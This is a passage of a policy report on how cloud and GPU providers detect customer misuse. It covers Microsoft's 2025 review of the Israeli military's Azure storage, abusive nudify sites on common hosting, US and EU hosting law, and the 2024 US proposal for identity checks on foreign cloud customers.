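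These proofs work only if the customer is willing or required to provide them. An AI company might volunteer one to win a hospital's business. The phishing gang has no reason to, and a developer hiding a training run could provide an accurate proof for one job while doing the training elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes that developers declare every job as training or inference when they load it, and that the hardware certify the declaration. This would require a rule covering all the relevant chips.

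A provider could rent out confidential GPUs only to customers that prove they are running an approved filter, which would check prompts and answers without the provider's staff reading them. This rule would suit customers that want privacy and don't object to the filter, but a criminal gang could avoid it by renting an ordinary machine.

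## Microsoft's 2025 review of an Israeli military unit's use of Azure

A provider that cannot or will not read a customer's files can still check its own records. Microsoft did this in 2025 when it investigated Israel's Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that a military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure. Microsoft examined its own bills, documents and messages, and says it never opened the ministry's files. Based on what it found, it ended some of the ministry's services.

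### From the first reports to the final summary

Early in 2025 several news organisations reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold Israel's Ministry of Defense software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including translation. The Associated Press journalists Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the company had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

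On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli army unit that intercepts communications, much as the National Security Agency does in the United States. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian had obtained. The reporters wrote that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure, which the unit then used to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's own servers had previously held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects.

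Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians on its services. After publication, the army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of what it sells to the ministry.

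On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore told the ministry that it was ending certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

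Covington finished its work after that memo, and its factual findings did not change. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft does not report the ministry's answer, but it mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

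Later accounts often claim that Microsoft admitted more than it did. According to a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice centre in Seattle, Microsoft confirmed in June 2026 that its cloud stored mass surveillance data. Microsoft made its admission in September 2025 and confirmed only "elements" of the reporting. Neither Smith's memo nor the final summary names Unit 8200 or describes the contents of the files.

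### What business records can establish

Microsoft lists financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, "among other records". Consumption data show which account used a service, how much it used, when and in which region. Like other billing data, they are hard to falsify.

They are much weaker evidence of what the customer stored. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine equates this with about 200 million hours of audio, which implies:

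11,500 terabytes ÷ 200 million hours ≈ 58 megabytes per hour

That is roughly the quality of an ordinary music file. Telephone speech can take a tenth of the space, so the same storage might hold two billion hours of calls. Alternatively, it might hold about five million hours of high-definition drone or camera video, at 2.25 gigabytes an hour. The reporters could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

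The rate of growth can say a little more. Israeli sources described an ambition to store "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasts three minutes, and recordings take up 58 megabytes an hour:

1,000,000 calls × 3 minutes = 50,000 hours of audio

50,000 hours × 58 megabytes ≈ 2.9 terabytes for every hour of collection, or about 70 terabytes a day

An account that grew by 70 terabytes every day and deleted almost nothing would look like a continuous archive, but backups from a large organisation could look similar. Microsoft would have reason to ask the customer what it was storing, but could not tell from this pattern alone.

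Emails and internal documents can reveal some of a system's purpose, because the employees who build it have to discuss what it is for. One intelligence source told the reporters that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. If an employee had written that down, Covington could have found it without opening any recordings. But such messages record only what the customer told Microsoft, which may be incomplete or false.

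| Claim in the press reports | What business records can show | What Microsoft has said |
|---|---|---|
| The military kept a great deal of data in the Netherlands | Amount, place and dates of storage | It found evidence of storage use there, but gave no amount |
| It processed data with AI | Which services the account used, and how heavily | It found evidence of AI use, without details |
| The files were calls by Palestinian civilians | Nothing, unless someone at Microsoft wrote it down | It has not said what the files were |
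| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes | Almost nothing | It found no evidence of harm in May 2025 and has published no finding on this since |

Microsoft did not need to prove the third and fourth claims to act. It had evidence that matched a detailed accusation, and it could ask the ministry for an innocent explanation. That may be enough for a company to stop selling a service, though a court would need far more to convict someone of a crime.

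### Why the journalists knew first

Smith thanked the Guardian and wrote that its reports drew partly on sources outside Microsoft with information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is true of the customer's intelligence officers, some of whom spoke to reporters, because Microsoft has no way to interview them.

It explains less about the leaked documents, which were Microsoft's own. Microsoft said in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied. Both limits are real, but they do not explain the first review's failure, because the calls were reportedly on Azure, in Microsoft's data centres. The shareholder proposal quotes the first limit as if it applied to the Azure case.

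The first review may have addressed a different question. Microsoft's May statement focused on whether its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, and a large archive in the Netherlands would not by itself have indicated whether it had. In August the reporters named a unit, a type of file and a location, so investigators knew which accounts to examine. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". It has not explained which of the September evidence the first reviewers had already seen.

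Some information may also have reached Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary but not its headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down in May 2026, and several other managers reportedly left. The Guardian reported that investigators had also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's final summary mentions none of this, but in it the company promises to review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Clearances matter here because an employee who is forbidden to discuss a military project cannot easily warn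 a compliance officer about it.

### Technical access, privacy promises and the law

Microsoft said it did not open the files in order to protect customer privacy, and did not claim that it was unable to open them. Azure encrypts stored files by default with keys that Microsoft manages, but customers can manage their own keys or encrypt files before uploading them. If Unit 8200 encrypted the recordings itself, Microsoft could have stored all 11,500 terabytes without being able to play any of the calls. Microsoft has not said which arrangement applied. If the unit sent transcripts to an Azure translation service, Microsoft's systems processed them in readable form, even if no employee saw them.

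Of the obstacles it faced, Microsoft emphasised its promise to customers. Smith wrote that the company does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation". That wording leaves open access in other types of investigation, and Microsoft does let employees examine some flagged prompts on its generative AI services. A provider can write a contract that permits or restricts access, as CoreWeave's standard terms and its tighter agreement with Meta show. But a defence ministry would be very unlikely to sign a contract that let a foreign company open its intelligence files whenever a newspaper made an accusation.

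US law restricts what a provider may disclose more than what it may read. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 punishes people who break into stored communications, but exempts access that the service provider authorises. It forbids companies that offer storage to the public from revealing the contents to others, with exceptions such as customer consent, an emergency that threatens someone's life, or the protection of the provider's own rights and property. The Act probably would not have stopped Microsoft's lawyers from opening the files, but it could have limited what they told anyone else. How it applies to a foreign government ministry's data stored in the Netherlands is less certain. The Act is looser about billing and usage records, which a provider may generally share with private parties but not with the US government without legal process or an exception.

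The Act's ban on disclosure does not cover a storage company if the customer has authorised it to read the contents of their files for purposes other than storage and processing. A contract that allowed broad monitoring might therefore weaken the customer's legal protection against disclosure.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits reading more directly. A company that stores personal data for a customer is normally a "processor", which may handle the data only on the customer's documented instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a "controller" for that use and needs its own legal justification. Microsoft could have argued that it had a legitimate interest in enforcing its terms, but its investigators would have been listening to private calls by people who had never agreed to be recorded.

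The GDPR applies to a processor's EU operations even when the customer is outside the EU, so Microsoft may face questions about the storage too. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by the shareholder campaigners Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties took action in December 2025. IPJC cites the council's complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator. A processor that believes an instruction breaks the GDPR must tell the customer immediately, but neither the GDPR nor US law gives it a general duty to search stored files for wrongdoing.

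### What Microsoft should have known

Campaigners argue Microsoft had enough warning without opening any files. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) points to years of reports by the United Nations, rights groups and the media about the risk that technology companies would contribute to abuses of Palestinians. Human Rights Watch and five other organisations asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the September decision and made a similar request. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says employees had raised the same risks since 2024.

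The leaked documents strengthen this argument. According to +972 Magazine, they describe daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit, and a plan to move up to 70 per cent of the unit's data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Yet according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*, Microsoft told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store. Both accounts could be true if the engineers never learned, or never reported, what the files contained. Even so, a company that spends years building a special system for an intelligence agency has an obvious reason to ask what the agency will store there.

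The argument against opening a customer's content is that the practice would put other customers at risk. A newspaper may store the names of its sources on Azure, and an opposition party may store its membership list there. If Microsoft opened files whenever someone made a serious accusation, governments would soon make accusations to get files opened. In 2021, more than 90 civil-society groups made a similar argument against Apple's plan to compare photos with known images of child abuse before people's phones uploaded them to its cloud. They warned that governments would press Apple to search for other material, and Apple later abandoned the plan.

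Military customers have similar fears about foreign providers. +972 Magazine reports that Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict services to Israel. If Microsoft began reading military customers' files, many customers would encrypt them or move to another provider, and Microsoft would lose even the information it now gets about their usage.

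The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of what the campaigners ask for does not involve reading files. They want closer checks on contracts, better use of employees' warnings and more disclosure afterwards. Microsoft's own changes do not include monitoring stored content either. The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, clearer guidance for employees and closer oversight of security clearances. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review, which Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) had already announced to shareholders that November.

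An anonymous channel works only if employees trust it. In 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had protested against its dealings with Israel. Microsoft said they had seriously breached company policy, while Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the dismissals may deter others from reporting harm. Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech* quotes No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of technology workers, accusing Microsoft of scapegoating a few managers while it continues to supply the military.

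The investors also complain that Microsoft's final summary sets no deadlines and does not say whether the stored data helped the military choose targets. They count at least 635 active Israeli military subscriptions, so the services that ended in September were probably a small part of the relationship. In December 2025 a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well its human-rights checks work won 26.34 per cent of the vote, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* by PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. A similar proposal goes to a vote on 8 December 2026, and AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the board opposes it. In June, The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) covered the changes the company had promised.

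### Why rented GPUs would have revealed less

Microsoft's evidence was unusually good for a cloud misuse case. It knew who the customer was, and the relationship had lasted for years, leaving documents from engineers, managers and a chief executive. By contrast, a person who rents one GPU with a credit card may never exchange a message with the provider's staff.

The services also produced informative records. An archive built over years appears on every monthly bill, whereas a GPU job may finish overnight. Managed AI services usually meter functions such as translation and speech recognition separately. A huge, growing archive combined with heavy use of speech recognition and Arabic translation would suggest a particular kind of work without anyone reading the stored data. Microsoft has not published a breakdown of the ministry's use of these services.

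If the unit had instead rented GPU machines and run an open-weight speech model on them, the bill would have shown chips, hours and perhaps a large flow of data from storage, but not that the software was transcribing calls. If the unit had also kept the recordings on its own servers and sent them to the machines encrypted, there would have been no storage figures from the Netherlands. Microsoft could still have ended the rental, but its evidence would have come almost entirely from the journalists' sources and from what its own employees had written.

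## Abusive-image sites that outsiders found on ordinary cloud hosting

Microsoft learned about the Israeli military's archive from journalists with inside sources, but when a customer runs a public website, outsiders may need only a web browser to find misuse. On "nudify" sites, for example, a visitor uploads a photograph of a real person, usually a woman or girl, and an AI model returns a fake nude picture. Many of these sites use the same hosting and content delivery services as ordinary businesses.

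### The 2025 survey and later counts

In July 2025 the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos examined 85 of these sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, published online by Indicator. He and an editor reviewed each site by hand, collected data from several outside services, and inspected the sites' source code. Based on the code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, or 73 per cent. Google supplied a log-in button for 53.

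The figure of 62 combines hosting with content delivery, so it does not show that Amazon or Cloudflare stored all 62 sites. A content delivery network, Cloudflare's best-known business, keeps copies of web pages close to visitors and passes other requests to the site's own server, which any company may supply. The Google figure counts use of a log-in service, not hosting, though a site needs a Google developer account to offer it.

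Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* looked again at ten of the leading sites a few months later. Together they received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. Five used Cloudflare, and six let visitors log in with a Google account.

The 2026 studies used new samples, so they show how the trade developed but not what happened to each of the original 85 sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 sites that could be found with ordinary searches, which together had about 40 million unique visitors a month. A 2023 investigation by the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to only 34 services, so part of the increase comes from the wider search.

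In another study, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and news alerts, according to Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026). They found AI-made sexual images of people who had not consented on 88 sites, 38 of which existed mainly to publish such images. They then used public lookup tools to identify the companies that served each site. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the counts in the last row below.

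| Study | Sites examined | What the sites do | Main providers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, July 2025 | 85 | Make fake nudes | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62; Google log-in on 53 |
| Indicator, late 2025 | 10 leading sites | Make fake nudes | Cloudflare on 5; Google log-in on 6 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, March 2026 | 181 | Make fake nudes | Cloudflare on 104; Vercel, a web-hosting company, on 28 |
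| Morgan, Farid and Nightingale, February to March 2026 | 88, including 38 dedicated sites | Publish fake images | On the 38: Cloudflare in 33 of 43 hosting identifications; Google security certificates on 31 |

The 43 hosting identifications come from 38 sites because the lookup tools sometimes named more than one host. They may also overstate Cloudflare's role as a host, since a public lookup of a site that uses its delivery network returns Cloudflare's address instead of the original server's. WordPress objected to its inclusion in the study, and its spokesperson told Cole that WordPress is free software anyone can install and that the organisation behind it has no control over sites that use it. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a separate commercial service, does host websites.

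Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the sites' domain names, and that it blocks advertising on sites with such content or suspends the advertisers' accounts. Cloudflare, the email company Proton and the domain seller Namecheap did not respond to her.

Researchers have a good reason not to publish the sites' names, because a list would send visitors to them. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, left out direct links to sensitive material and offered the sources on request. A provider could get the names privately in the same way. Google could also search the websites registered for its log-in service, which outside researchers cannot do.

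### What happens to a complaint

A host that does not inspect its customers' sites depends on reports from victims, researchers, journalists, child-protection hotlines and the police. Victims usually do much of this work. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) describes how victims must turn to the platforms both to gather evidence and to ask for removal. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) calls the reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome. A victim also has to know that the picture exists. A nudify site may send it only to the person who ordered it. The victim may then find out when a classmate passes it round, and have no web page to report.

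When a complaint arrives, the host first has to find out which customer it concerns and whether the company stores the site or only delivers it. Then it has to judge the content, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and a good fake looks real. Morgan and her colleagues limited their sample to recognisable celebrities partly so that they could tell which images were fabricated. A host can't rely on recognising the person when the complaint is about a private individual. A site that openly advertises nude pictures made from anyone's photograph is easier to judge, because its home page describes the service. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found people recommending general photo and video editors for this purpose, and those editors' home pages may give no hint of it.

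A Dutch case from 2026 shows how little a host may do before public pressure builds. In late March CNN reported that a pornography site carried more than 20,000 videos labelled as showing sleeping or unconscious women. The videos were recordings rather than AI images, but a company hosting AI images would be in the same position. The site's servers belonged to the Dutch company NFOrce and had been in the Netherlands since at least 2024. *Porn website at center of CNN investigation into sexual abuse taken offline* (Fox, Vandoorne and Kennedy, 2026) reports that NFOrce gave the site 12 hours to respond after Dutch media picked up the story. The site replied that it had removed the prohibited files and banned repeat offenders. Dutch authorities took the site offline in early May, about six weeks after CNN's report. NFOrce said that it does not moderate its customers' content and that people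 must report specific web addresses before it can review them.

NFOrce's rule makes sense for a complaint about one video, but someone who reports 20,000 videos would have to list each one. The company could have treated the reporting as a complaint about the customer instead.

Each company that serves a site can remove something different:

| Company | What it can remove | What is left |
|---|---|---|
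| Operator of the site | One picture, or one user's account | Copies that others have saved |
| Web host | Files in storage it manages, a whole server, or the customer's account | The web address and the operator's backups |
| Content delivery network | Its own copies and its delivery service | The site on its original server |
| Domain registrar | The web address | All the files |
| Log-in, advertising or payment company | Its own service | The site, with fewer users or less income |

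A host that rents out a virtual server cannot delete a single picture without accessing the customer's machine. Providers usually avoid doing this, and Microsoft avoided it in the Israeli case. The host can instead cut the server's connection, close the account or ask the customer to remove the picture.

Cloudflare responds to abuse differently depending on the service and the type of complaint. Its *Transparency Report H1 2025* states the principle that a response should fit the service involved. According to Novaknown, the report lists 1,475 terminations over child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, but no domains that the company cut off voluntarily.

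Copyright owners have had more success. Cloudflare's *Innovating to address streaming abuse* says the company acted on 54,000 reports about hosted content in the first half of 2025, compared with 1,000 in the previous six months. It also used those reports to look for similar behaviour elsewhere, and closed another 21,000 hosting accounts. Film studios and sports leagues can pay people to search for copies and file complaints in bulk, while a teenager whose classmate has made a fake nude of her has no such staff. A host could still use her complaint to search for related accounts, as Cloudflare did.

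The nudify trade would suit that kind of search, because many of its sites share owners. Using only public clues, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of linked domains. Public registration records don't show who owns 144 of the 181 domains, but a host has payment details and log-in addresses, which could connect sites that look unrelated from outside.

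### How fast a site can return

According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, most nudify sites use tools that let their operators quickly set up the same site at another provider. It argues that action by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a large part of the trade, but that the effect would last only if providers worked together. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes a network that had nearly 500 linked domains and was at one point registering about 30 new app websites a week. A host that needed a week to handle each complaint could not keep up with that rate.

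Sites that store large collections are harder to move. Engadget's *Leading deepfake porn site is shut down for good* reports that one of the best-known deepfake porn sites closed in 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A notice on the site attributed the closure to the permanent loss of that service and the site's data, and said the site would not return. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums to see what followed this closure and the passage of a new US law. As the title indicates, the material survived both.

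In June 2026 the US government seized two domains that carried fake sexual images of famous women, in what prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports that Italian police alerted the US authorities and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspected administrator. The arrest may matter more than the seizure, since an operator who still has the files can buy a new domain for a few dollars. French investigators counted about 300,000 images of 14,000 people, which had accumulated before the site closed.

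### The GPUs behind the website

All these studies examined the public side of the business. When someone uses a nudify site, the browser sends the photograph to the website. The website passes it to a GPU that runs the image model, then returns the result. The GPU may be in another country and belong to another company. Because the browser never contacts the GPU, the site's code and public lookups may not reveal who supplies it.

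The published counts cover hosts, delivery networks, domain sellers, certificates, advertising, email and payments, but not GPU suppliers. Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. GPU suppliers have no category of their own and would probably belong under "critical service providers". It is therefore unknown whether Amazon's part in the 2025 survey included GPUs.

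An outsider has nothing to report to the GPU supplier, because a complaint needs a web address or a picture and a rented GPU has no public page. The supplier can see no more of a nudify customer's work than of the phishing gang's. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, nudify tools usually run on general open-weight image models, so a supplier that knew the model's name still could not tell what it was being used for.

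Nor is the job large. The busiest of the 181 sites had about 9 million visitors a month. Suppose each visitor made one picture, and each picture took a GPU five seconds:

9,000,000 pictures × 5 seconds = 45,000,000 GPU-seconds

45,000,000 ÷ 2,592,000 seconds in a month ≈ 17 GPUs

Both assumptions are guesses, but a customer with 17 GPUs, or even 100, would look like any small AI company. Most of the 181 sites would need far fewer.

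A complaint about the website could still lead to the GPUs. If one company supplies both the web hosting and the GPUs, it can close the customer's whole account. If they come from different companies, the web host's traffic records would show where the site sends the photographs, and the host could warn the GPU supplier. If the site uses a content delivery network, that network would first have to identify the web host. None of the studies tested this, and privacy rules or contracts might prevent the companies from sharing the information without a legal order.

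### What the law asks of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, counts both web hosting and cloud computing as hosting. A host is not liable for illegal material a customer stores if the host does not know about it. Once the host knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access. EU countries may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity.

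The Act also requires every host to accept complaints electronically. A complaint should explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location. The sender must normally give a name and email address, except when reporting child sexual abuse. A complaint counts as knowledge of the illegal material only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. When the host removes something, it must usually tell the customer why. Delivery networks generally have lighter duties, such as removing a stored copy once they learn that the original has gone.

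A company that rents out GPUs is also a host under this law, at least for the files on its disks. The law seldom requires it to act, because no one is in a position to send it a complaint.

US law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most civil claims over what their customers publish, even after a complaint. It does not cover copyright claims or federal criminal prosecutions. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its separate protection against copyright claims, which helps explain why copyright complaints get results.

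Under a separate rule, a US provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. The rule covers realistic computer-made images as well as photographs. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law expressly exempts providers from having to search for the material. A legal duty to search might harm prosecutions, because courts could treat the provider as acting for the government and exclude evidence it gathered without a warrant.

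The reporting rule covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public, so it applies to rented compute. A GPU supplier that found abusive images while repairing a customer's machine would have to report them. A supplier that never looks for them would have nothing to report, whereas AWS checks images on Bedrock.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of adults or children, including AI fakes, without consent. If the image shows an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

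The 48-hour rule applies to public services that mainly carry users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Few web hosts and almost no GPU suppliers fit either description. The criminal offence covers publishing, so it may not apply to a nudify site that sends a fake only to the person who ordered it, but it does apply to a customer who posts the picture.

From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act will prohibit AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Act's prohibitions apply to those who put AI systems on the market or use them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company that only rents out machines does neither, but a cloud provider that offers its own image model is supplying an AI system.

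The ban may still affect rented compute indirectly. The Digital Services Act covers illegal activity as well as illegal content, and a host can lose its protection by ignoring either. Once nudify services are illegal in the EU, a credible report that a customer is running one on rented GPUs could give the supplier the knowledge that triggers its duty to act, even if the report identifies no specific image. No court has ruled on this yet, and someone would still have to find out which company supplies the GPUs.

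## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

A web host that receives a complaint can find the account behind a site, but the name on the account may be false. In 2021 the US government asked the industry what cloud providers required from new customers. It heard of no common standard, though providers usually asked for an email address and a means of payment. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. The proposal covers nearly every kind of rented computing power, from a small web server to thousands of AI chips.

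### Two executive orders and a draft rule

The proposal was originally a response to hacking, not AI. A hacker abroad can rent a server in the United States and use it to attack American targets. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, explains in *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* that the traffic then appears domestic, and that hackers set up, use and abandon accounts before anyone can investigate them.

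On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers of rented computing power to verify foreign customers' identities, and allowed the department to restrict accounts from particular countries or people. The department asked for comments that September and received 21.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their customers, and for providers to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that might help hackers.

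The Department of Commerce covered both orders in one draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the draft drew on many of the comments from 2021 (BIS, 2024). The public had until 29 April to comment.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. It was still on the department's list of planned rules at the end of 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

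President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the reseller duties. The 2021 order is still in effect, so the department could still finish the rule on general identity checks. That order also mentions "sub-lessees" of cloud services, which might support a narrower version of the reseller duties. The government has dealt with renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through a separate export rule.

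### What providers would collect and verify

The Department of Commerce's definition of covered services includes any product, even a free trial, that gives customers processing, storage or network capacity on which they can run software they choose. Virtual machines, whole physical machines and content delivery networks all count. A managed AI service probably falls outside the definition if customers can only send prompts to a model that the provider has chosen.

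Each provider would write a customer identification programme, a set of procedures suited to its size, products and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's full legal or business name
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
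- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider can collect the last item only as the customer uses the account. A company would also have to say where it is registered and name its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would not need a passport number or other national identification number, because the department thought checking these would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

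The provider would then have to verify the details until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could use documents, other methods, or both. Its programme would have to include rules for when to refuse an account, what an unverified customer could do in the meantime, and when to close the account. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, because honest people sometimes fail identity checks.

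American customers would face fewer checks. Once a provider had made reasonable efforts to confirm that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule would no longer apply to the account. It would apply again if a foreigner later bought a quarter of the company. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as US providers, so a customer might avoid the checks by signing up with one. Commenters had argued in 2021 that covering subsidiaries would exceed the order.

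Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or after its last use. Every year they would certify their programmes to the department and state how many foreign accounts remained unverified. The department could demand a copy of a programme within ten days, order changes or request an audit. A violation could bring a civil fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

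The department estimated the cost to American companies at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is so wide partly because it did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 affected companies and the high one 1,837, including every telecommunications reseller in the country. It put the work of identifying a customer and recording the result at 20 minutes on average. For a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year:

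100,000 customers × 20 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours

That is about 17 full-time employees, which a large provider could easily afford. A small one would have fewer customers to check but would still have to write, update and certify a programme.

### Resellers and foreign training runs

A reseller can prevent the original provider from learning who uses its machines. Under the draft rule, American resellers would count as providers and run their own identity checks, although they could adopt the original provider's programme. Foreign resellers are harder for the US government to regulate directly, so the rule would regulate them through their suppliers.

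Under the draft, an American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met most of the same standards. The provider would send the Department of Commerce a list of its foreign resellers and an annual certification for each. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not checking customers, or was making no real effort to prevent hacking, it would have to start closing the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

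The provider would still see only the reseller's account. The foreign reseller would hold the names of the people using the machines, and its employees might check them carefully or accept anything. The department admitted that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential.

Under the proposal, a provider would have 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a covered AI model, counted from when the deal took place or when the provider learned of it. The provider would count as knowing about a deal if it was aware that one was highly probable or deliberately avoided the facts. The report would identify the customer and its owners, and give the estimated number of calculations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's measures for protecting the finished model from theft.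 A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier, which would pass the information on.

In the department's examples, an American company that invested in a foreign one and paid partly in computing credits would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the foreign company would use the credits to train a covered model. A job that began below the technical limits would become reportable if a change of plan took it above them. If one company trained the model on machines in another company's building, the first company would file the report. The draft left the technical limits to later notices, so readers could not tell from the text exactly which models it covered.

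The 2021 order also let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a named foreigner with a pattern of misusing American cloud services, or for customers from a country that was the source of many such cases. Each measure would last up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have 180 days before they had to apply it. That delay makes more sense for a measure against a whole country, where providers would have many legitimate customers to deal with, than for one against a hacker who changes servers every few days.

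### An exemption for providers that look for abuse

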